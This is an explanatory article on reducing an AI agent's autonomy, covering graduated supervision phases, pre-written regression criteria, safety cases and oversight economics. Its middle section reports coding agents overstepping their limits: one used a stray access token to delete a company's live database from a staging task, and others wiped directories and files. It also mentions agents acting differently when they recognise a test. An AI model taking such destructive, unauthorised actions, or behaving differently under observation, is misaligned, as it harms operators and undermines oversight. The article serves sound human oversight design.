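# Rolling back AI autonomy: stop signals and regression criteria set before deployment

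## What it means to roll back an AI system's autonomy

Rolling back an AI system's autonomy means returning the system to closer human supervision after its operator had relaxed it. The system stays in service, often with the same software, but it may do less before a person checks its work. A company might let a program pay refunds on its own for three months, find that it has started paying the wrong customers, and go back to having a clerk approve every payment.

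Rolling back autonomy mainly concerns AI agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot can mislead the person who reads its answer, but an agent can move money before anyone has read anything, so organisations usually begin with close supervision and loosen it as good results accumulate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this graduated autonomy and recommends that wider autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default". Individual users also loosen supervision as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience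 do so in more than 40%.

### Capability and permission

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls autonomy "a deliberate design decision" and defines it as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each step, but a weak agent can have a lot. The paper's example is an agent that has only a calculator and works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised.

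One framework sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It keeps the model, the tools and the request (for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) constant and varies only the user's role, so that capability doesn't affect the sorting.

- As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, suggesting search terms or completing lines of code.
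- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the plan and the tasks with the agent and can take over any of its work at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives directions and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take the work over.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot go on, because it needs a password for example, or when it is about to do something consequential.
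- As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

An autonomy level applies to one agent in one setting. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, the tools or the environment.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) builds the same separation into a company's approval procedure by giving every agent two grades. The capability grade runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. The permission grade runs from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where the agent decides alone within policies that people have set. Reviewers grade capability first, which limits the permission grade, and then choose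 a permitted level based on whether the risk is acceptable.

Both of the deployed systems they describe run one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised (C4), but the company keeps it under supervision (A3) because a careless repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is graded C3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. If conditions change, the company can move the first system from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. That would be the plainest form of autonomy rollback, although Zheng and colleagues present it as an option, not as something that has happened.

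The two frameworks do not quite agree. Zheng and colleagues limit a system's permission by its capability, so a C1 tool never rises above A1, whereas Feng and colleagues allow a simple agent to run alone on a simple task. This difference hardly matters for rollback, because both frameworks allow permission to be reduced while capability stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that autonomy can also change independently of capability in practice. Anthropic found that the longest stretches Claude Code works without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability alone had driven it. Anthropic concedes that run length is a rough measure, since a better model may finish sooner, but the pattern fits users who extend trust at their own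 pace.

### Four phases, from shadow to unattended

Suppose a hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. It can issue the payment and edit the customer's account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent because it involves judgment and exceptions. The guide also lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight until confidence in the agent has grown. The retailer therefore extends the agent's permissions in phases, each a period at one autonomy level.

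In the **shadow** phase, the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but none are carried out. Clerks still decide every case, and the retailer compares their decisions with the agent's. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its side effects. Britain's National Health Service has used this approach with software that reads chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that radiologists could not see any of the software's output. The team used the results to choose settings and to prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

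In the **approval** phase, the agent prepares each action and a person approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. This phase provides a convenient measure called the correction rate, which is the share of checked outputs that a reviewer had to change or reject. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) computes this rate separately for each skill, over a window of consecutive outputs. An agent that handles returns well may still be poor at disputed charges, and a single overall rate would hide that.

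In the **review afterwards** phase, the agent acts immediately and people check its work later. The retailer's clerks review each day's cases the next morning. Mistakes now reach customers, so this phase suits actions that someone can still correct a day later.

In the **unattended** phase, auditors check only a sample of cases, and the agent hands over requests it cannot settle. The retailer can still change the agent's instructions or take cases away from it, so this phase leaves people more control than the observer level of Feng and colleagues. Their term "approver" also means something different from approval here. Their approver hears only about obstacles and consequential actions, while a clerk in the approval phase sees every case.

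Other authors make similar distinctions using different terms. The closest match is a medical paper, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), which describes four configurations.

| Phase | When a person checks | Poursoltan and colleagues | Weber and Taneja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Later, with no action taken | Silent deployment | L0, sandbox |
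| Approval | Before every action | Human-in-the-loop | L1, draft |
| Review afterwards | Soon after the action | Human-on-the-loop | No equivalent |
| Unattended | On a sample, or when the agent hands over | Automated | L2, autonomous |

Poursoltan and colleagues stress that their configurations need not follow one another and that more automation is not in itself the aim; for many medical uses, approval may be the right permanent arrangement. Different parts of a system can also be in different phases at the same time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent at T-Tech that divides its traffic into clusters by topic. The agent first learns from logs of human work, then suggests actions that operators accept or correct (copilot mode), then acts while a person still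 reviews the closing step (calibration), and finally completes cases alone. Topics with too few examples stay in copilot mode. In production, the agent completed 45% of sessions by itself, and operators' active time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 seconds to 139, with no statistically significant change in quality.

Few published AI systems can make changes themselves, at least in the one field where someone has counted. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2026) audited 22 language-model systems that help engineers keep online services running. Fourteen only advise, six can investigate but change nothing, and two can alter the live service within tight limits. The audit judged autonomy by what researchers had evaluated, so companies may privately allow more.

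### The vocabulary of going back

A *readiness criterion* is a condition a system must meet before it moves to a less supervised phase. For the refund agent, it might be a correction rate below a set figure over a month of approved cases.

A *stop signal* is an event or measurement that counts as evidence against the current level of autonomy. A single payment to the wrong customer or a slow climb in the correction rate could be one. A stop signal alone only gives someone information. It becomes part of a *regression criterion* when the operator writes down in advance how large or frequent the signal must be to trigger a return to a more supervised phase. (Regression here means going back a phase, not the statistical technique.) For example, the operator could specify that if auditors correct more than a certain percentage of cases in a week, with the percentage filled in, clerks will approve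 every refund from the next morning. "Keep an eye on corrections" is not a regression criterion because it sets neither a threshold nor a consequence. Much of the material for these criteria comes from the evidence that originally justified the autonomy.

The *fallback* is the people, procedure, or simpler system that takes over after the rollback. For the retailer, it is clerks, and enough of them must be available when the rollback happens. *Restoration* means giving the autonomy back under stated conditions.

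T-Tech's system has all of these parts. It tracks several measures for each cluster, including how often operators refuse to let the agent close a case and how satisfied customers are. When a measure crosses its limit, the system switches off automation for that cluster alone and operators take over in copilot mode. Engineers use the new data from the operators' work to retrain the models, then reset the confidence threshold and repeat calibration before automation resumes. Borovkov and colleagues' controlled trials measured time and quality with automation in use, so they provide evidence for the automation but little evidence of how well the limits catch problems.

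### Neighbouring measures

In software, "rollback" usually means a version rollback, which restores an older release. This can accompany a rollback of autonomy, but the two address different problems. If the refund agent goes wrong the day after a model update, reinstalling the old model may fix the problem entirely. If customers have discovered a new trick for getting undeserved refunds, the trick will probably work on the old model too, and closer supervision would help more. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with robots and other systems built from AI components, distinguishes a hard rollback, which immediately removes a new version, from a soft demotion, which moves it to sandbox or shadow status, and a profile demotion, which confines it to lower-risk environments. Both kinds of demotion keep the component but limit what it may do, so they are much closer to a rollback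 of autonomy.

Blocking a single action is a smaller intervention than a rollback because the agent keeps the same autonomy for the next request. In the T-Tech system, a second model scores each consequential step, and a low score sends that step to a human operator. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists such escalation triggers as a common pattern, alongside approval before an action and review after it. A sudden rise in blocks may be a stop signal.

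Rolling back autonomy also differs from undoing an action. The Singapore Consensus calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does. Reversal corrects a past action, for instance by recovering a payment, whereas a rollback changes what the agent may do on its own when it handles the next payment. The retailer may well need to do both after a bad week.

After a rollback to the approval phase, the refund agent still reads the messages and drafts the decisions, whereas a shutdown ends its work altogether and clerks have to start each case from scratch. Shutdown is the better choice when even a proposal could do harm, or when an intruder may have gained control of the agent.

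### The refund agent in figures

The retailer's agent receives 1,000 requests a day. Clerks check every case in the approval phase, and auditors check a random 200 a day in the unattended phase. At the normal correction rate of 2%, this means about 20 corrections a day in the approval phase and about 4 in the unattended phase. The agent performs equally well in both phases, so the retailer has to compare correction rates rather than counts.

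Most corrections fix small errors, such as a refund a few dollars too high. A serious error is a wrongly paid refund over $500 or a change to the wrong customer's account. The retailer wants fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 cases, which at this volume means fewer than one every ten days. In ten days the agent will also produce roughly 200 cases that need correction, and auditors in the unattended phase will see about 40 of them.

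## Why autonomy should be revocable and the criteria written in advance

The retailer's 2% correction rate was measured in the approval phase, with that season's customers and a clerk reading every draft. Those conditions will change. Requests in January, when people return Christmas presents, differ from requests in June. Customers who want undeserved refunds have more reason to study the agent once it pays without a clerk's approval. The retailer may connect the agent to a new warehouse system, or the supplier of the underlying model may replace the model. The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would lapse after a change of model or tools, but the customers can change without anyone announcing it.

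A longer approval phase would solve some of this, since it could run through January, but it still couldn't show how the agent performs without the clerks present.

The argument for making autonomy revocable rests on this uncertainty about the system, while the argument for writing down the conditions in advance rests on how people behave once they have committed themselves. A reader could accept either argument without the other.

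### What the power to revoke is worth

Economists worked out the relevant idea for wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but it cannot bring back a valley that it has flooded. If people may learn more in the meantime about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, which a calculation misses if it averages over today's uncertainty as though nobody would learn anything more. Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it independently in the same year. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses Arrow and Fisher's term, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and it disappears if any one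 is missing.

An irrevocable grant of autonomy resembles the dam. Few organisations would make one on paper, but a company that dismisses its refund clerks has come close to making one, even if its policy says the autonomy can be revoked. Unlike the government, which learns about the valley by waiting, the retailer can learn some things about its agent only by granting it autonomy. If the grant is revocable, the retailer can learn them without committing itself.

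Suppose that, compared with the approval phase, autonomy earns the retailer an extra $10,000 a month if the agent is sound and loses $40,000 a month if it is not. The retailer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound and plans for 12 months. Over that year, a sound agent would earn an extra $120,000 and an unsound one would lose $480,000.

| What happens | Calculation | Value over 12 months |
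|---|---|---|
| The retailer cannot revoke | 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 480 | 0 |
| It revokes every unsound agent after one month | 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 40 | 88 |
| It notices trouble in only half of unsound agents | 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 480) | 44 |
| It always notices trouble, but also revokes a tenth of sound agents after one month | 0.8 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 10) − 0.2 × 40 | about 79 |

The irrevocable grant is worth no more than keeping the clerks' approval for the whole year. The power to revoke makes the same agent, with the same chance of being unsound, worth 88. (Strictly, this is the net gain from keeping the choice open. Investment theorists call that an option value too, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, sets out how it differs from the quantity that Arrow and Fisher defined.)

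The third row assumes that the retailer never notices trouble it missed in the first month. With the numbers chosen here, all three revocable cases follow one formula: 88 × (share of unsound agents caught − share of sound agents wrongly revoked). The value of being able to revoke autonomy therefore depends on how well the retailer's signals distinguish unsound agents from sound ones. A retailer that revoked half of each group would gain nothing.

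The same arithmetic can lead an operator to deploy too early. An irrevocable grant of autonomy is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent is sound exceeds 0.8. If the retailer were certain to catch every unsound agent after a month, a revocable grant would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.25, which would justify deploying an agent that is probably unsound. If half the unsound agents go undetected, the threshold rises to 0.68. Operators seldom know in advance what share of problems they will detect, so revocability is a poor reason to relax the readiness criteria.

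### Why people act late on bad news

The example also assumes that the retailer revokes autonomy as soon as it sees trouble. In practice the decision may fall to the manager who argued for autonomy. Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people stick with a choice while its results get worse. In the best-known experiment, from 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play a finance executive. The company put $10 million into one of its two divisions, and after seeing five years of results, the students divided another $20 million between them. Some students had made the first choice themselves, while others had inherited it from a colleague. Those who had picked a division that went on to fail gave it the most new money.

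That result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the task to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the division that was doing better. But the study left out one step, in which Staw's participants briefly justified their first choice. Organisations usually write such a justification before they grant autonomy, so the omission may matter.

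*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 400 people and confirmed half of the original finding. People who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it $8.4 million on average, against $7.0 million from people who had inherited it. Successful divisions showed a similar gap, $11.5 million against $9.0 million. But participants gave less to a failing division than to a successful one, the reverse of what Staw found. People do seem to respond to bad results, but those who made the original choice start out more favourable to it. A manager who made that choice would probably roll back the refund agent eventually, but later than a newcomer would.

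Staw's critics sometimes object that experiments on students with imaginary money are a poor guide to organisations. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) ran a test in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who did not make the first, as a remedy.

Managers may also have a social reason to leave an AI system's autonomy in place when it performs badly. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people placed more trust in decision makers who stuck with a failing course. A manager who reduces the system's autonomy after a bad week therefore risks looking unreliable. If the company agreed the rule beforehand, the manager who follows it is keeping their word, which ought to make the decision easier, although the experiments did not test this.

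*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) comes closer to testing written criteria. It compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change the policy if the project missed them, which is nearly a regression criterion. Another was to judge people on how they made decisions rather than on the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to replicate the effects of judging people this way. It lists no attempt to replicate the finding about targets, so that finding rests on the original study.

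The other experiment concerns investors, who tend to sell shares that have gained and keep shares that have lost. In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) let some participants in a laboratory market set price limits at which the computer would sell for them. Those participants sold more of their losing shares, which reduced the bias. The bias did not fall significantly among participants who received only a reminder of their selling plan when the price hit a limit. A laboratory market is very different from a refund desk, but a criterion that only sends the manager an email closely resembles the reminder, so the result is some reason to attach a definite response to each threshold.

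### Drift, and the example of clinical trials

Standards can also slip when nobody is defending a past decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found an eroded ring after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, judged that the remaining safety margin was enough and recommended flying on. The next damaged ring then looked normal because they had seen one before. Vaughan found that people mostly followed NASA's procedures at each step, while the range of damage they thought acceptable grew.

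On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster manager objected that they were proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. The company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. The engineers had the right signal and a usable threshold, but they had to defend both in one evening, with incomplete data, against people who wanted to launch.

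The refund agent could drift in a similar way. If the reviewers accept any monthly rise in the correction rate of up to half a percentage point, the rate can climb from 2% to 5% in six months without anyone objecting. A fixed limit between those rates would catch the drift, but the retailer has to choose it while 2% still looks normal.

Medical researchers set their stopping rules before collecting any data, for a related reason. A drug trial's results fluctuate as patients join. If researchers checked every month and stopped whenever they liked, they would sometimes stop after a lucky run and declare a useless drug effective, and after an unlucky run they could always ask for another month of data. So the trial's protocol states when they will check the results and how strong the evidence must be (calculated later for the refund agent), and an independent committee usually examines the results.

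The retailer is more exposed to the second temptation, because someone can always put a bad week down to chance and will quite often be right. Without a rule set in advance, colleagues have no good way to tell whether that judgement is sound or just hopeful. The rule still depends on the organisation keeping to it, and AI laboratories have weakened some of their own written promises.

### What revocation cannot undo

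On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. It tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

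The agent's task was confined to the test version, but it could reach everything because it found an access token (a string of characters that works as a key) in an unrelated file. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that the founder, Jeremy Crane, did not know it also permitted deletions. An operator can hardly withdraw a permission it does not know it has given. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token gave far more access than the work required and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

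PocketOS had put explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Crane could have withdrawn the agent's permission at any moment, but the first sign of trouble came only when all the damage was done. In the earlier example, the unsound agent loses 40 before the retailer revokes the grant. If it did all 480 of its damage in the first nine seconds, the revocable grant would be worth 0, the same as the irrevocable one.

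Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes about 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS, during which three months of reservations were missing. Once Railway's chief executive stepped in, his team restored everything from disaster backups within half an hour. The backups had existed all along, but the deletion had made them look unavailable.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how the system around it is built. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so if the same agent made the same mistake again, there would be two days to notice it.

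Revoking an agent's permission after a deletion prevents the next one, but the first can be repaired only if it is reversible. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need a person's approval at every autonomy level, including the unattended phase. The agent must also be unable to give that approval itself, so Crane proposes a confirmation that only a person can complete, such as one sent by text message.

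The retailer could work out what it would take to reverse each action the refund agent is permitted to take. Erasing a customer's order history is permanent, so a clerk approves it in every phase. A refund of more than $500 to the wrong person may be hard to recover once it is paid. If the retailer holds such payments for a day, the clerks who review cases the next morning can still cancel them, so the agent can keep handling them without prior approval.

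The problem persists in newer models. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These anecdotes don't establish how often agents do this, but they do show how little time a person would have to step in.

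### Unforeseen failures and lost work

Nobody at PocketOS was likely to write a regression criterion about domain tokens in unrelated files. Written rules cover the failures someone has already imagined, which may not include the most serious ones.

A catch-all criterion can partly cover failures that nobody predicted. For example, the retailer could decide that if nobody can explain a serious error within one working day, every case of that type will need a clerk's approval until somebody can. This rule works without a list of possible failures because it depends on what the operator understands. But "explain" needs a definition. Engineers can rarely say in full why a language model produced a particular output, so a strict reading would trigger the rule every time. A workable standard might be that engineers can reproduce the error and identify the input or change that caused it.

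The catch-all brings back some of the discretion that written criteria were meant to remove. The damage is limited if managers can use it only to add a reason for reducing the agent's autonomy, never to set aside a threshold the agent has crossed. Similarly, a clinical trial's monitoring committee can recommend stopping the trial for a harm not listed in the protocol.

The other common objection is that rollbacks throw away useful work. This is partly right, and false alarms matter more as the agent becomes more trustworthy. In the example, wrongly revoking a tenth of sound agents loses about 9, which is small compared with the 88 that revocability adds. But suppose the retailer has better evidence and puts the probability of soundness at 0.95. The irrevocable grant is then worth 90 and perfect revocation 112, so the power to revoke adds only 22. Wrongly revoking a tenth of sound agents would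 use up nearly half of that, and if the retailer wrongly revoked a little over a fifth, it would do better with no power to revoke.

Two things limit the loss from wrongly revoking autonomy. First, the example treats every revocation as permanent, but a retailer that investigates can give the autonomy back. Restoring it to each wrongly revoked agent after two months would raise the value in the original example from about 79 to about 86. Second, an agent returned to the approval phase still works on drafts, so the retailer loses only the extra gain from autonomy.

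Keeping the option open costs money even if the retailer never uses it, because the retailer must have clerks who can take over. In the original example, it could spend up to about 7 a month on this before the cost exceeded the option's value. With the more trustworthy agent, the limit falls to less than 2.

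## Deriving regression criteria from the evidence of readiness

Before the retailer lets its refund agent run unattended, someone has to argue that the agent is ready. They might say that clerks corrected only 2% of its decisions last month, that it almost never makes a serious error, and that the payment system holds every large refund for a day. Any of these claims could be false, or become false later, and the retailer can usually say what it would notice if that happened. Those observations supply most of its regression criteria, so the retailer can start from the claims it already relies on instead of trying to imagine everything that can go wrong with an AI agent.

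### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers set out arguments of this kind in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the refund agent, the claim might be that reviewers would correct about 2% of its decisions, and the evidence would be a month of clerks' corrections. The argument holds only if next month's requests resemble last month's, the software stays the same, and the clerks read the drafts they approved.

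A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cites Rushby and colleagues' suggestion that searching systematically for defeaters may counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The best time to search is before the promotion, because nobody yet has a decision to defend.

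The procedure has five steps:

1. List the claims on which the decision to promote the agent rests.
2. Beside each claim, write the evidence for it and the phase in which the evidence came in.
3. Write down what must stay true for that evidence to count in the next phase. The usual assumptions are the same model version and instructions, the same tools and permissions, the same types of case, monitors that were working and reviewers who were paying attention.
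4. For each claim and each assumption, write the observation that would defeat it.
5. Check that somebody will still be able to make that observation after the promotion.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording the results. It has fields for the claim or evidence, the underlying assumptions, the event that would trigger the defeater, how to monitor for it, how to respond and what risk would remain. If the retailer can't fill in the monitoring field, it has found a weakness but has no stop signal for it yet.

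Teams can easily skip checking what people can still observe once the agent runs unattended. Auditors then read only a fifth of the cases, so promoting the agent removes four-fifths of the checking that justified the promotion.

### Safety performance indicators

Makers of driverless vehicles already tie measurements to claims in this way. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to attach *safety performance indicators* to the safety case and keep measuring them once vehicles are on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a particular claim. The quantity supports the claim until it crosses the threshold, at which point the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

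The definition excludes much of what companies measure. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which passengers care about but which may have little to do with crashes. Similarly, the retailer will want to know the refund agent's average reply time, but a week of slow replies is no evidence that the agent has paid the wrong people.

Unlike an indicator, a regression criterion must also specify a response. Koopman and Kane warn against assuming that every violation should switch something off. Suppose a safety case claims no more than one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, the claim may still be true, so engineers have to check the whole fleet's record to see whether the incident fits that rate or is part of a trend.

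Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, because no indicator catches every way for a claim to fail. They propose further indicators that check the first ones. One raises an alert when a loss occurs even though no lower-level measurement had crossed its threshold. For the retailer, this would happen if a customer phoned to report a stranger's address on her account while every figure on the dashboard was normal. The retailer should then review its list of claims, since one is missing or badly measured. Ratiu and colleagues describe this as initial work and support it by analysing the argument, without a trial on real vehicles.

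UL 4600 also forbids developers from relying only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Developers need leading indicators too, such as unexpected activations of a backup system.

### Three claims about the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has run the approval phase for a month, which gives it 30,000 checked cases, and wants to move the agent towards unattended work.

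| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers would correct about 2% of decisions | About 600 corrections in 30,000 cases | Same model, tools and mix of requests; attentive clerks; auditors who apply the clerks' standard | A correction rate in audited cases that stays clearly above 2% |
| Fewer than 1 case in 10,000 has a serious error | No serious error in the same 30,000 drafts | As above; serious errors still come to light when no clerk reads the case | More serious errors than the claim allows, from audits, complaints or bank disputes |
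| The agent cannot erase an order history without a clerk's approval, or pay out a refund over $500 within a day | Engineers tried to make it do both in a test system and failed | The account and payment systems enforce both limits; the agent can reach no other credentials | One history erased without approval, or one large refund paid early |

The claim about corrections concerns a rate, so no single correction counts against it. Even if the claim is true, auditors will correct about four cases a day, so the retailer needs enough cases to tell a real rise from chance.

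The rate can also fall because the auditors get bored and approve everything, which makes the agent look better than it is. The retailer therefore needs a separate defeating observation for the assumption that reviewers are attentive, and can get one by planting cases with known errors and counting how many the auditors find. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks of this kind. They also distinguish three reasons measured quality may drift: the agent has become worse, the experts it learned from now work differently, or the scoring standard has changed. Only the first calls for a rollback in their scheme. If the retailer tightens its refund policy in March, a jump in corrections that month may be due more to the policy than to the agent.

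The claim about serious errors will have the weakest support once the clerks are gone. Auditors will see about one serious error in five. Complaints will reveal some of the others, but a customer who wrongly receives $600 has little reason to report it. The retailer could also audit every refund over $500, which would cover wrong payments but not changes to the wrong account. Without some additional check like this, the retailer would be promoting the agent based on a claim it can no longer check.

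One counterexample refutes the claim about what the agent cannot do. Lee and colleagues call this a control-based claim because it rests on limits outside the model, not on the model's own refusal. PocketOS, the car-rental software company that lost its database, had also relied on a control-based claim, that an agent working in the test version could not harm the live one. The misplaced access token had made this false before the agent deleted anything. A search for stray credentials would have shown that an assumption behind the claim was false, but the claim itself was not seen to fail until the data was lost. The retailer will usually get an earlier warning by checking an assumption directly, where it can.

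### Evidence that no longer applies

If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the retailer's record of 30,000 cases is still accurate, but it describes a different agent. The retailer has then lost most of its reason to trust the agent, even though it has learned nothing bad about the new model.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes a distinction that explains this case. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired, and *applicable* if present conditions match those under which it was collected. A grant of autonomy needs evidence that is both, so an operator can withdraw the grant if either property is lost, without concluding that the agent has become worse. This may make the withdrawal easier to accept for the manager who argued for the promotion, since nobody has to say the original decision was wrong.

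Shajari built the distinction into software that governs a simulated trading agent. In one scripted scenario, the model, its instructions and its tools stayed the same while the market moved into conditions the agent's evaluation had not covered. The software withdrew permission for live trading, cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and limited the agent to proposing orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to familiar conditions, the software restored the permissions. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, which did not affect the permissions.

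Another scenario applied two policies to the same evidence and the same change in conditions. The agent lost live trading under the cautious policy but kept it, with a limit of $5,000, under the more tolerant one. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine the response, and two retailers could reasonably write different regression criteria for the same claim.

The software also refused an order that it had authorised before the permissions shrank but had not yet sent to the simulated broker. The retailer's large refunds are in a similar position during their one-day hold. A rollback that applies only to new requests would let those refunds go out under the old permission.

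These scenarios show that the software follows its rules. Shajari wrote both the software and the scenarios, and specified by hand which evidence depended on which conditions. None of the scenarios tested step-by-step promotion or demotion for bad behaviour.

If the retailer changes the model, its evidence about corrections and serious errors no longer applies. Its evidence for the one-day hold still does, because the payment system enforces that limit whichever model is running. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of a component each measurement came from. A retailer that does the same can quickly see which evidence it has lost.

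If this rule is read strictly, every new model means another month of approval, and an agent whose supplier releases a model every month would never leave the approval phase. Companies are often tempted to argue instead that a new version is safe because earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety tests. Lee and colleagues give this argument as an example of inductive reasoning and add that such induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. A retailer could compromise by deciding beforehand which changes count as minor and what tests they must pass. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools through a set of test cases that includes attempted attacks, and blocks the release if there is one unauthorised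 use of a tool.

All this depends on noticing the change. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may alter a model without telling the companies that use it, and Shajari concedes that old permissions stay in force after a change nobody has noticed. The retailer can reduce the risk by requiring a fixed model version in its contract. Shajari also leaves open the problem that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently in real use. Evidence could then be authentic, recent and collected under the right conditions, and still mislead.

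### Why losing autonomy is not the reverse of gaining it

The agent is ready when all three claims are true and unready when at least one is false. But the retailer has only evidence about the claims, which may be too thin to settle them, so the criteria for promotion and demotion aren't exact opposites. Promoting the agent requires good support for every claim, while demoting it requires evidence against one claim or the loss of support for one. In many weeks, the evidence meets neither set of criteria.

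A wrong promotion also costs the retailer four times as much as a wrong demotion, based on the monthly figures used earlier, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence before promoting than before demoting.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, makes promotion slower than demotion. A task must spend at least three work cycles at the lowest of four tiers before promotion, then five at the second and eight at the third. With two-week cycles, reaching the top tier takes at least 32 weeks. Demotion is immediate after one critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team no longer has enough people to check the work. The staffing criterion is derived from readiness, since the team must confirm that it can staff the checks before a task is promoted. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara's reason is that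 organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more. The numbers are Bara's estimates, and no team has yet tested the framework in the field.

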